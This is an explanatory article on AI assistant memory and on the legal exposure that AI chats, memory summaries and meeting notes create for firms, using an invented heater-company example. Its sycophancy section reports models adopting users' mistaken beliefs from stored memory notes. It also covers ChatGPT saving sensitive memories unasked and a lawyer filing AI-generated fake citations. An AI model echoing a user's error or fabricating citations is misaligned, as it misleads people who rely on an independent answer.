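Companies that sell AI memory say users want it, and most users probably do. It is less clear what they want it for. Someone who asks for memory may want the lifelong archive Altman describes, or may only be tired of explaining the same job, project and preferences in every new chat.

These wishes require very different amounts of storage. The heater firm's engineer would save time if ChatGPT knew which heaters they work on, which safety standard applies and that their manager likes short reports. Those facts fit in perhaps 50 words, and most will stay true for a year or more. Storing them doesn't require a log of every chat since March.

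### What users say

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. The users thought ChatGPT's memory, unlike a person's, was detailed, accurate and free of emotion, and did not forget. They also thought being remembered helps to build a relationship, with ChatGPT as with people. But most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them, and wanted to see and control more of it.

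Twenty interviews can show how people react, but not how common each reaction is. Still, if most of these users had wanted a complete archive, they would have been pleased to learn that ChatGPT had kept a lot.

AI Productivity's *AI Companion Founder* offers a weaker hint. It reports that a solo developer called Jake built a companion app, Dusk AI, around long-term memory because users of such apps constantly complain that the AI forgets. His users praised the memory, but those with dozens of stored facts weren't necessarily the most active, and some of the keenest had very few. He wondered whether some people like a companion that starts afresh each time. This is one founder's reading of one small app, and people may use a companion a lot for reasons unrelated to memory.

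### Memories nobody requested

OpenAI says ChatGPT's original saved memories relied on cues from the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked how often users gave such cues. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who obtained their chat histories under the GDPR and donated them. The histories show each time ChatGPT updated its memory, so the researchers could look at the message just before each update.

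There were 2,050 memory updates, spread over 65 of the 80 people. Users had requested only 84 of those updates, or 4%, and ChatGPT had started the rest on its own. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) later found a similar share, with users requesting fewer than 5% of 7,051 updates.

The 4% figure is probably a little low. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". The examples they give are all English, although more than 60% of participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. But even if it missed four out of five requests, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the updates.

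Users may want memories they didn't request, and many would be glad not to have to ask. But the figures show that the contents of a memory are poor evidence of what the user wanted kept.

The engineer never typed "remember this", but that is very little evidence about whether ChatGPT saved the remark about the thermostat. A better reason to doubt it is that ChatGPT saves something after only a minority of messages, about 9% even in conversations that produced at least one memory.

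Dash and colleagues used an AI model to sort the entries ChatGPT had saved and judged that 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, while 52% included something about the user's state of mind. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over big career decisions. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories, despite OpenAI's efforts to steer ChatGPT away from saving it unasked. The model's labels matched human ones only about three-quarters of the time, so these shares are approximate.

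The researchers also judged that 84% of memories came directly from what the user had written. That is good for a summary, but about one in six memories had a looser basis. The people Chen and colleagues interviewed, who thought ChatGPT's memory was accurate, were therefore slightly overestimating it.

### Fifteen things people wanted forgotten

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to describe an occasion when they had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people and sorted the information into 15 categories. The table lists the categories with invented examples from the heater firm, since most of them could easily come up at work.

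| Category | How it might reach an assistant at work |
|---|---|
| Identifying information | Typing a home address into a delivery form |
| Health | Asking how to word a sick note |
| Finances | Asking whether a pay offer would cover a mortgage |
| Legal and administrative matters | Drafting a letter about a visa |
| Professional identity and career | Polishing a résumé for another employer |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Planning leave around fertility treatment |
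| Romantic relationships | Rewording a message to a partner over lunch |
| Family and close relations | Arranging shifts around a parent's care |
| Risky relationships with other people | Preparing a complaint about a supervisor |
| Emotional vulnerability | Admitting to dread before a presentation |
| Negative self-image | Writing "I'm no good at this job" |
| Traumatic events | Explaining an absence after an assault |
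| Stigmatized activities | Asking what the firm's drug test detects |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Asking how to respond to a remark about an accent |
| Religious, political and other beliefs | Requesting time off for a religious holiday |

Privacy law gives extra protection to some of these, such as health and religion. It has no special category for low self-esteem or a feud with a colleague, but people wanted those forgotten too. Sometimes people wanted only some facts within a category remembered. A user might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

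The survey included only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how many users feel that way. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues chose not to report how often each category came up. The list of categories looks fairly complete, at least for English-speaking Americans who could recall an incident. No new category appeared after the first 96 people, although the researchers recruited another 50 to check.

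Half-formed ideas about work have no category of their own. The closest is career-sensitive information, which covers anything that could damage a person's standing. The engineer's warning might fit there if it turned out to be foolish, but it is about a thermostat, and most people worried about what an assistant knew about them.

Many of the people had shared the information because they needed help, for instance with a relationship or a legal problem. Others had said more than they meant to while upset, drunk or short of sleep. Advice to be careful about what they typed would not have helped either group much.

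### A gate in front of memory

Xu and colleagues then built Fence, a filter that acts before anything enters an assistant's memory. Users start with all 15 categories protected and untick any they don't mind the assistant remembering. A small AI model checks each message against the remaining categories. If one matches, the assistant can still use the information to answer, but the whole conversation stays out of memory and, by default, disappears after 24 hours. Users can relax the rule for any conversation.

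Fifteen people who had wanted something forgotten tried the same task with Fence and with ordinary controls that let them delete memories afterward. Twelve found it easier to understand what Fence would remember and why. The typical trust rating was 4 with Fence and 3 with ordinary controls, and usability improved by less. Mental effort was slightly lower with Fence, but the difference could be due to chance. These were first impressions of a prototype, collected by its designers from people likely to welcome it.

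How the participants used the ordinary controls may be more informative. The researchers asked them to assume they no longer wanted the information kept, and only three of the 15 found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. Several participants weren't sure whether any of these steps would have removed the information.

The participants also wanted some things remembered. One let the assistant remember their profession so that they would not have to explain it again. Another wanted an ongoing assistant to get to know them a little. People who used AI for long projects valued memory more than those who asked occasional questions, mostly because it saved them from repeating themselves. These accounts are the clearest sign in these studies that people want memory for continuity, although they come from very few people.

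A gate also makes mistakes. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, and that one sensitive line would keep an entire chat out of memory, even one that had run for months or years. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the small model missed nearly a fifth of the labels human judges had given, and about a third of the labels it gave were wrong. Larger models missed only 6% or 7% but gave wrong labels about as often.

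By default, Fence would delete chats that the heater firm may need to keep. A milder setting leaves a chat in the user's history but keeps it out of memory. This suits an office better, because the assistant stops bringing up the subject and the firm's usual retention period still applies to the chat.

### Keeping without reopening

Well before AI assistants, people kept far more than they used. For *The Character, Value, and Management of Personal Paper Archives*, Whittaker and Hirschberg (2001) surveyed 50 workers at a corporate research laboratory during an office move. The researchers expected the move to prompt a big clear-out, since much of the paper was by then available digitally. Instead, the workers kept large archives and said they valued them highly. Only 49% of the material was unique to its owner. The rest was copies of public documents and things the owner had never read.

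Whittaker and Hirschberg compared workers who filed papers as they arrived with workers who left them in piles. They expected the filers to have small, well-used archives, but the filers kept more papers than the pilers and opened them less often. The researchers suspected that filers put papers away before knowing whether they mattered, and were then reluctant to throw them out because of the effort spent filing. ChatGPT's saved memories involve the same early guess about importance. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, calls every note a prediction that something will matter later.

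Digital storage made it easier to keep things but not to find them. Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010), in *Easy on That Trigger Dad*, asked 18 parents to find their own photos of important family events from more than a year earlier. The parents failed to find almost 40% of these photos, partly because they had taken so many and barely organized them.

Search helps, at least with text. In 2011, Whittaker and other researchers followed 345 people as they looked for old emails more than 85,000 times. People who had built elaborate folders relied on them, but succeeded no more often than people who searched. This suggests that if an assistant can search old chats, its users need not organize them in advance.

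People often keep digital files for reasons other than expecting to use them again. Sweeten, Sillence and Neave (2018) asked 45 people why they held on to files. Some thought a file might come in handy, while others found deleting too much trouble or felt anxious about it. Others, especially at work, wanted evidence in case of a later dispute. In *Digital Hoarding Behaviours*, Neave and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire with 424 adults and tested a revised version on another 203. Hoarding was common in both groups, and people hoarded email most. Employees with data protection responsibilities hoarded more than others. Their jobs may require them to keep more, but a firm would normally put these same employees in charge of deletion.

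*It's Not That Important* (Bergman and colleagues, 2009) proposed an easier choice than deletion, letting people move unimportant files to a gray area at the bottom of a folder. The files were then out of the way but still available. An assistant could treat an old chat the same way by keeping it in the log but leaving it out of the memory summary.

Sellen and Whittaker (2010) drew on this kind of research in *Beyond Total Capture*, a critique of lifelogging projects such as Bell's. They argued that the builders of these systems had concentrated on capturing and storing data and had little evidence that it helped anybody. They wanted designers to start with what people use memory for, and listed five uses: recollecting an experience, reminiscing, retrieving information, reflecting on patterns, and remembering to do something.

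One part of the critique is out of date, because an AI model can now read an archive that its owner would never reopen. The list of uses still helps. The heater firm would have gained little from an archive that could produce the engineer's remark on request, since nobody knew to ask for it. The firm needed a one-line reminder, set for a date before the product went on sale, for the engineer or the person signing off the product to check the thermostat.

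### Whether memory improves the work

According to OpenAI's own scores, ChatGPT is getting better at using information about a user. Those scores don't show whether memory improves an assistant's work. A fair test of that would give the same model the same tasks with and without memory.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) includes a test in which an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, answers a series of questions by querying a database. The agent sees the correct solution after each question and can leave notes for later. Every question starts a new session, so the agent carries forward only its notes. According to a Korean developer forum's summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), memory raised the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, and that of the smaller Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833.

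Those are large gains, and much office work resembles the test because similar problems recur in the same systems. But few offices would give an assistant the right answer after every attempt, and without that feedback it could save a wrong method as easily as a right one.

The report's most quoted result comes from the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges as they advance. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that one model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while another kept nine and won four. (Lorica's summary says ten files rather than nine.) *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the first model recorded every battle, item and character it met over 10,000 steps. Many of these notes soon went out of date, and the model spent its effort searching them. The second saved mainly plans and rules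 that it had tested.

This is weak evidence in favor of forgetting. The model with 413 files was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the one with nine was the much newer Fable 5, which would surely have played better even with identical notes. The large number of files may have reflected the older model's weaker judgment more than it caused the poor result. A clean test would have run the same model with each set of notes.

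Lorica reports a comparison from the same work that does hold the model constant. More explicit instructions, such as to read its notes, test its assumptions and save only what it has checked, raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. So the quality of notes can matter a great deal, but the result doesn't show that fewer notes are better.

A saved note helps only if the system finds it. One agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software picked only six memories to show it before each task. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, about a quarter. At the heater firm, ChatGPT could have saved the thermostat warning and still not mentioned it when the engineer came back to the product.

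Wrong and outdated notes can do harm. In the Pokémon game, a note gave the wrong location for a building, and the agent kept going the wrong way until a background review checked the note against the original log and corrected it. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

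Illingworth's own example is closer to office life. He had told an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. In his field, AI and education, much of the best material then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out. He noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers the tool should have caught. He had set the rule himself, so a system that saved only what users asked it to save would have kept it too.

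### Agreeing with the user

Memory can also make an assistant agree with its user when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, measured how much memory increases it.

They started with about 600 questions that have agreed answers, roughly two-thirds on science and medicine and a third on moral choices. For each question, they had AI models write an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a plausible but mistaken belief. They then asked a model the question without the conversation, with its full text, and with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had taken from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model got right without the conversation but answered with the user's mistake when given the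 conversation or the notes.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Correct on science and medicine | Correct on moral choices | Sycophancy on moral choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full text | 87.9% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 85.7% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 86.3% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 85.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

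With memory, the model got about two fewer answers right per hundred questions on science and medicine. Its accuracy fell severely on moral choices, where each question had two possible answers and the model did little better than chance with Mem0's notes. The other four models tested showed the same pattern to different degrees.

The full conversation did much less harm than the notes, even though it contained the same mistaken belief. Bensal and colleagues think the problem is how the systems take notes. The systems extract short statements, mainly from what the user said, and drop the surrounding discussion, including any correction from the assistant. When the assistant had argued against the belief in the earlier conversation, later agreement fell with Zep's notes but hardly changed with Mem0's. But when the user accepted the correction, sycophancy on the moral questions with Mem0's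 notes fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

Suppose a manager at the heater firm tells an assistant in March that customers who report burns have usually misused the product. The assistant replies that some of the reports mention the thermostat. The memory system saves "Manager believes most burn reports come from misuse". In November the manager asks how seriously to take a new complaint, and the assistant answers with the saved line in its context but not its own reply about the thermostat.

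Models adopted users' correct beliefs from memory just as readily. When a model had been wrong and the user right, notes of the user's view led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions and around 40% of the time on science. The effect therefore depends on how often users are right. An expert may gain from an assistant that adopts their views, but someone asking for a second opinion loses the main benefit, which is an independent view.

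The study used simulated conversations, and every one in the main test contained a mistake, so the rates show what can happen after a user has been wrong, not how often it happens in ordinary use. It tested memory products separate from ChatGPT, whose own memory may behave differently.

Other research makes the result hard to dismiss, though. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study with Penn State researchers in which models often became more agreeable when they had a stored profile of the user. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the study used real people's conversations, and models also began to mirror a user's opinions if they could infer them.

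*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) looks at how the mistake gets into memory. Its benchmark tests whether personal agents that update their own memories save a user's claim, and where. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that once a claim is in memory, the system can bring it into a later chat without the user repeating it. The user may not remember having made it.

### Notes or the full log

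If notes lose the context that keeps an assistant honest, an alternative is to keep every chat and have the model search the originals. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) tested this for Hatchery, a software company. Agents that searched their own raw logs did best on all the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, adding a background process to reorganize the logs did not help.

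That result supports keeping everything. It also fits the finding that full conversations cause less flattery than notes, and the old email study in which search did as well as folders. But the result comes from a company's report on its own tests, and most questions in memory benchmarks are about things that appear only in the logs, so an agent with complete logs has an advantage by design.

The logs may add nothing on ordinary software work. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports "zero performance benefit" from letting coding agents search transcripts of earlier sessions, as long as they had other sources of context. The writer had no commercial reason to publish this, having once called such transcripts "the new oil" and worked at a company that built a product on that belief. The post gives a conclusion more than a full experiment, but its explanation is plausible. A software team already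 keeps its code and change history, so most of what an agent would learn from old chats is already recorded somewhere better.

The two results are compatible if old chats help most when they hold facts recorded nowhere else. A firm whose staff put decisions, reasons and doubts into proper documents would then gain less from remembering their chats. Organizing those documents can help too. Lorica reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, agents answering merger questions that drew on several documents met 87% of the grading criteria with an organized wiki, against 73% with search alone.

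This makes the heater firm's 180-day setting look odd. If the memory summary outlives the chat logs, the firm keeps the version that leads to worse answers. Without logs, the background review that corrected the wrong location in the Pokémon game would also have had nothing to check against.

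## How AI chats and memories change legal exposure

If a customer burned by the heater sues, the firm's 180-day limit on keeping chats determines whether the court sees the engineer's own words or only a line in a memory summary. Suppose the burn happens on August 3, 2026, and the customer's lawyer writes to the firm on August 17. The firm's duty to preserve relevant material begins no later than that letter. The engineer's chat of March 10 will expire on September 6, so the firm has 20 days to stop the deletion.

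### Putting the assistant on hold

A firm that has only dealt with paper and email would tell the relevant staff to delete nothing about the heater and would suspend its 60-day email rule for them. Neither step stops ChatGPT's retention setting from deleting old chats. Someone has to remember that ChatGPT stores information too, and then either turn off the expiry or copy the relevant logs somewhere safe.

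The memory summary needs a different kind of legal hold because the system keeps rewriting it. An August entry about the engineer's work on a thermostat that may overheat could describe a finished project by November. Stopping deletion does not prevent these changes, so the firm would have to save a dated copy. Even that copy would be incomplete, since the summary users can see leaves out details the assistant can still use.

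No court seems to have ruled on whether the duty to preserve covers a memory summary, but Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic information, is broad enough to include one. Losing the summary does little harm if the firm keeps the chat log, because the customer can get the same information from a better source. If the log has expired, the summary may be the best written evidence left.

The customer's lawyers also have to work out whom to ask for the engineer's chats. Each side in a federal lawsuit must hand over what is in its "possession, custody, or control". OpenAI says it does not control its Enterprise customers' logs, according to a court filing by the publishers suing it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The demand would therefore go to the heater firm.

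| Where the remark might be | Who can preserve it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log in the firm's Enterprise account | The firm | It expires on September 6 |
| Memory summary in the same account | The firm, with the engineer's help | The system keeps rewriting it |
| The engineer's personal ChatGPT account | The engineer | It stays until the engineer deletes it |
| An email to the thermostat's supplier | The firm and the supplier | Each company's own schedule applies |

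The engineer's personal account is harder to handle because the firm can tell the engineer to keep those chats but cannot change the settings. American courts also disagree about when an employer controls an employee's private account, but the customer's lawyers can avoid that question by demanding the chats from the engineer.

A firm that misses the deadline may have a little more time. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the company removes an Enterprise customer's deleted chats within 30 days, so a copy of the engineer's chat might exist until early October. OpenAI doesn't promise to retrieve it, but a firm that noticed its mistake in September would have good reason to ask.

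### The New York Times and the delete button

OpenAI's 30-day limit on keeping deleted chats has an exception for legal obligations, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to keep chats that users thought they had deleted.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train its models. The newspaper also said that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced its articles, which made the chat logs evidence. The newspaper's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 about the duty to preserve the logs, but OpenAI continued to remove chats that users deleted.

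A year later the Times and other publishers asked the court to stop this. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that it had to consider its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. By May it still had not said whether it would set deleted chats aside without an order, and the publishers had given the judge reason to think there were many.

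On May 13, 2025, a court order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order mentioned only output logs, so it did not clearly cover saved memories or memory summaries.

The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. It also covered companies that used OpenAI's models in their own software, unless their contract had OpenAI store nothing. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, and OpenAI says the court confirmed the Enterprise exemption on May 27. A small firm on the Team plan therefore had less control over its deleted chats than a large firm on Enterprise.

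OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, and he refused on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users may have had that motive, but the order also preserved deleted chats about private matters such as an illness or a divorce.

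The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, after four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named. The agreement did not change either side's ordinary duties under Rule 37(e).

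OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open the stored chats, and only to meet legal obligations. The heater firm's logs were never among them because the firm uses Enterprise. But if the engineer had mentioned an overheating thermostat in a personal account in July 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would probably still have it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) points out that staff who used personal accounts for work may have put their employer's information under a legal hold without knowing it.

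### Twenty million chats

Separately from the order on which chats OpenAI had to preserve, the parties fought over which ones it had to hand over. The publishers wanted 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, about 0.5% of its logs according to the National Law Review, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to run keyword searches and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

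Wang rejected this in November, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. In her view, chats that copied no articles were still relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, the American copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says that the sample was random and left out business customers.

The heater firm would have a better chance of limiting a request by keyword, because the customer's lawyers want to know who was worried about the thermostat. A chat about holiday cover is irrelevant to that.

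OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to protect users' privacy. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". A less redacted version arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for exchanging evidence. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

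In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the Times sued and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also say it kept deleting chats after the May order and therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million chats in the sample. A "processing error" accounted for another 731,402 replacements. According to the filing, OpenAI had told the court it could not search its logs for particular content, but its witness conceded in April 2026 that it could.

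The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat as established that the logs contain substantial copying, and tell the jury so. OpenAI disputes their account and says they are seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

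Whoever is right about OpenAI, the heater firm should expect trouble if it claims that its chats are too difficult to search. Its staff use an assistant that searches their old chats, and the customer's lawyers will point that out.

### Which chats a firm can withhold

Once the heater firm has found the relevant chats, its lawyers can withhold any that the law protects. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither protects the engineer's remark in March, because the engineer was drafting a test plan and nobody expected a lawsuit.

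A chat from after the August letter is harder to assess. Suppose the manager responsible for the heater types the facts into ChatGPT, without consulting anyone, and asks how strong the customer's case is. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on chats of this kind.

In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner had used Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to prepare reports on his possible defense. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers said he had made them to talk to counsel, but admitted that they had not told him to.

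A week later, Rakoff (2026) explained in *United States v. Heppner* why the government could read the chats. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner also had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it can't give any. The work product claim failed because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in information from his lawyers, he had given up any privilege over it.

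Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer when the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge refused the demand (Patti, 2026). He held that it came too late and that the material was protected work product. A party loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. He reasoned that typing it into ChatGPT did not forfeit the protection because AI programs "are tools, not persons".

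In March, Colorado judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) considered both rulings in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* She sided with Patti and protected the AI material of Archie Morgan, another employee suing without a lawyer. She pointed out that Google stores millions of people's email, yet nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all privacy. But she made Morgan name any AI tool he had used on the company's confidential documents, since the name alone would not reveal his strategy.

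Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons why the Heppner ruling did not apply. Heppner was a criminal case, while the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by "another party or its representative", and a person without a lawyer is both client and advocate. The distinction between criminal and civil cases doesn't fully reconcile the rulings, because Rakoff had expressly disagreed with an earlier civil decision that protected a party's own material. A company in a civil case could therefore get different answers in New York and Colorado.

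Commentators also disagree about the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it, arguing that a chatbot is more like someone you talk to than like a notepad. For work product, the notepad is the better comparison, because protection depends on whether an opponent is likely to see the material. Privilege is harder to claim on any view, because it depends on a relationship with a lawyer.

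The heater firm's manager is in a somewhat better position than Heppner was. OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats by default, so the argument that the chats were not confidential is weaker. The manager's analysis could also count as work product in a civil case, at least before a judge who reads the rule as Dominguez Braswell does. If the firm's lawyers had asked for the analysis, the assistant might arguably count as their agent, a possibility Rakoff accepted.

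Memory adds a risk that none of these judges had to consider. Suppose the manager tells ChatGPT that the firm's lawyer thinks the thermostat is the weak point in its defense. Weeks later, the manager asks ChatGPT to draft an email to the supplier, and it includes the lawyer's opinion from memory. If the manager sends the email without noticing, the firm has disclosed legal advice to an outsider.

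Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from uploading confidential documents to any AI service unless its provider had agreed by contract not to train on them or pass them on. The provider also had to let the user remove all the confidential information on request. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* describes a second court that addressed the same question. Under an order like Morgan's, the heater firm's lawyers could not safely give the customer's medical records to an assistant that might keep a detail in its memory summary after they deleted the file.

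### If the chat has already gone

Suppose the heater firm told its staff in August to keep everything but forgot about ChatGPT, and the chat expired on September 6. Rule 37(e) applies because the firm failed to take reasonable steps to keep the chat, and neither the engineer's testimony nor the memory summary can replace what the engineer typed that day. A judge might let the customer's lawyers tell the jury that the firm lost the chat, or make the firm pay to look for other evidence. The heaviest penalties require intent, which forgetting a setting doesn't show.

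Courts have been much harsher on people who took active steps to delete messages. In a Delaware case over the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment, the controlling stockholder and senior officers received legal holds but did not check their settings on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. They then shortened the deletion periods on some chats to hours or less. In its opinion, the court called this reckless "at a minimum" and presumed certain facts against them. Delaware's version of the rule allows such presumptions for recklessness, while the federal rule requires intent.

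The case did not involve AI, but *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) discusses it together with AI-assisted legal advice as a lesson for company directors. If a manager at the heater firm received the hold and then switched to Temporary Chat, a ChatGPT mode that leaves nothing in the user's history, they would be doing much the same as the wrestling executives.

Two cases from 2026 involve deleted ChatGPT logs. One concerns Krafton, a video game company that bought the studio Unknown Worlds and then tried to avoid paying up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's results. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to handle the dispute, and the company followed most of its recommendations. According to a footnote in the judgment, quoted by eDiscovery Today (2026), he "admitted at trial that he had deleted specific, relevant ChatGPT logs". The judgment still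 quotes ChatGPT's advice in detail, so deleting the logs did not remove all the evidence.

Krafton lost because the court found that it had broken the purchase agreement by dismissing three executives without proper cause and taking control of the studio (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). Because those breaches decided the case, the ruling is weak evidence about how courts will punish deletion itself.

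The clearest penalty so far came in *Miller v. Regions Bank*, an Alabama employment case in which a lawyer filed a brief with fake AI-generated citations and deleted his ChatGPT logs to cover this up. The court suspended him in May 2026, according to Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs*. Lawyers owe the court duties of honesty that engineers do not, so the heater firm's staff would probably not face anything comparable for an expired chat. Nobody seems to have been penalized yet for losing an AI memory.

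### Three versions of one meeting

AI meeting notes can leave conflicting records of the same meeting, making it unclear which one to believe. Suppose the heater team meets on April 2 with ChatGPT taking notes, and the engineer says, "We can't rule out the thermostat." The software misses the "t", so the transcript reads "We can rule out the thermostat." According to the summary, the team discussed the thermostat and found no problem. But the action list includes a retest by the engineer, due April 30, because somebody asked for it later in the meeting.

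Before AI notes, the customer's lawyers would have had to question the people in the room, who might have remembered little. Now they have three contradictory documents with the same date. OpenAI's recording feature deletes the audio after transcribing it, so nobody can check which one is right.

The firm would rely on the transcript and the summary, and the customer would rely on the action list. The customer would ask why the team ordered a retest of a part it had just ruled out. If the engineer never did the retest, the list also shows that the firm planned a safety check and skipped it.

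Deleting the audio in April is lawful if the firm has no reason to expect a claim. After the August letter, the audio of a meeting about the heater would be the best evidence of what people said, so the firm would have to keep it or stop using the feature for those meetings. If the firm's lawyers attended, it would also have to keep the summary from going automatically to people outside the group entitled to their advice.

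### Cheaper reading for both sides

The strongest cost argument for destroying records was that lawyers had to read whatever a firm kept. AI chats would make that review far more expensive if people still did the reading. If each of the heater firm's 2,000 staff starts ten chats a day, the firm collects about five million a year. RAND found that unaided reviewers read 100 documents an hour at the top of the range. At that rate, reading the chats would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 lawyers.

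Software can do most of that review. Bloomberg Law's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) says AI tools "drastically reduce the time and tedium" of review, but gives no figures. Independent measurements of what AI review costs or how much it misses are hard to find, so the best available check is an example with invented error rates.

Suppose 5,000 of the five million chats are relevant to the lawsuit, and the software finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would pass about 54,000 chats to the lawyers, who could read them in about 540 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for all five million. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged chats would be relevant. The software would also miss 500 relevant chats, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether the engineer's remark is in one of them.

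The 19 billion redactions in the OpenAI case are evidence of what can go wrong when AI prepares documents for the opposing side. Even a very capable AI company using an AI tool took more than five weeks to deliver a usable version. If review were free, a firm would still have to pay to collect and process its documents, which accounted for about a quarter of the spending in RAND's cases.

AI also makes document review cheaper for the people suing. British American Tobacco had its lawyers' ratings, while the smoker who sued had nothing comparable. The burned customer's lawyer could now ask an AI model to sort the heater firm's chats by how much each would hurt the firm's case. A lawyer working alone could never have read them all, so cheaper review probably helps the customer more than the firm.

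The customer can search only what the firm has to hand over, and courts limit requests to what is proportionate. But a firm that keeps five million chats a year will eventually hold chats relevant to many different disputes. They will include remarks about pay, pregnancies and rival bids as well as thermostats, and a former employee or a competitor could ask for those relevant to their own case. As the cost of reading chats falls, the main reason to destroy old ones is increasingly what somebody might find in them.

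### When the chat helps the firm

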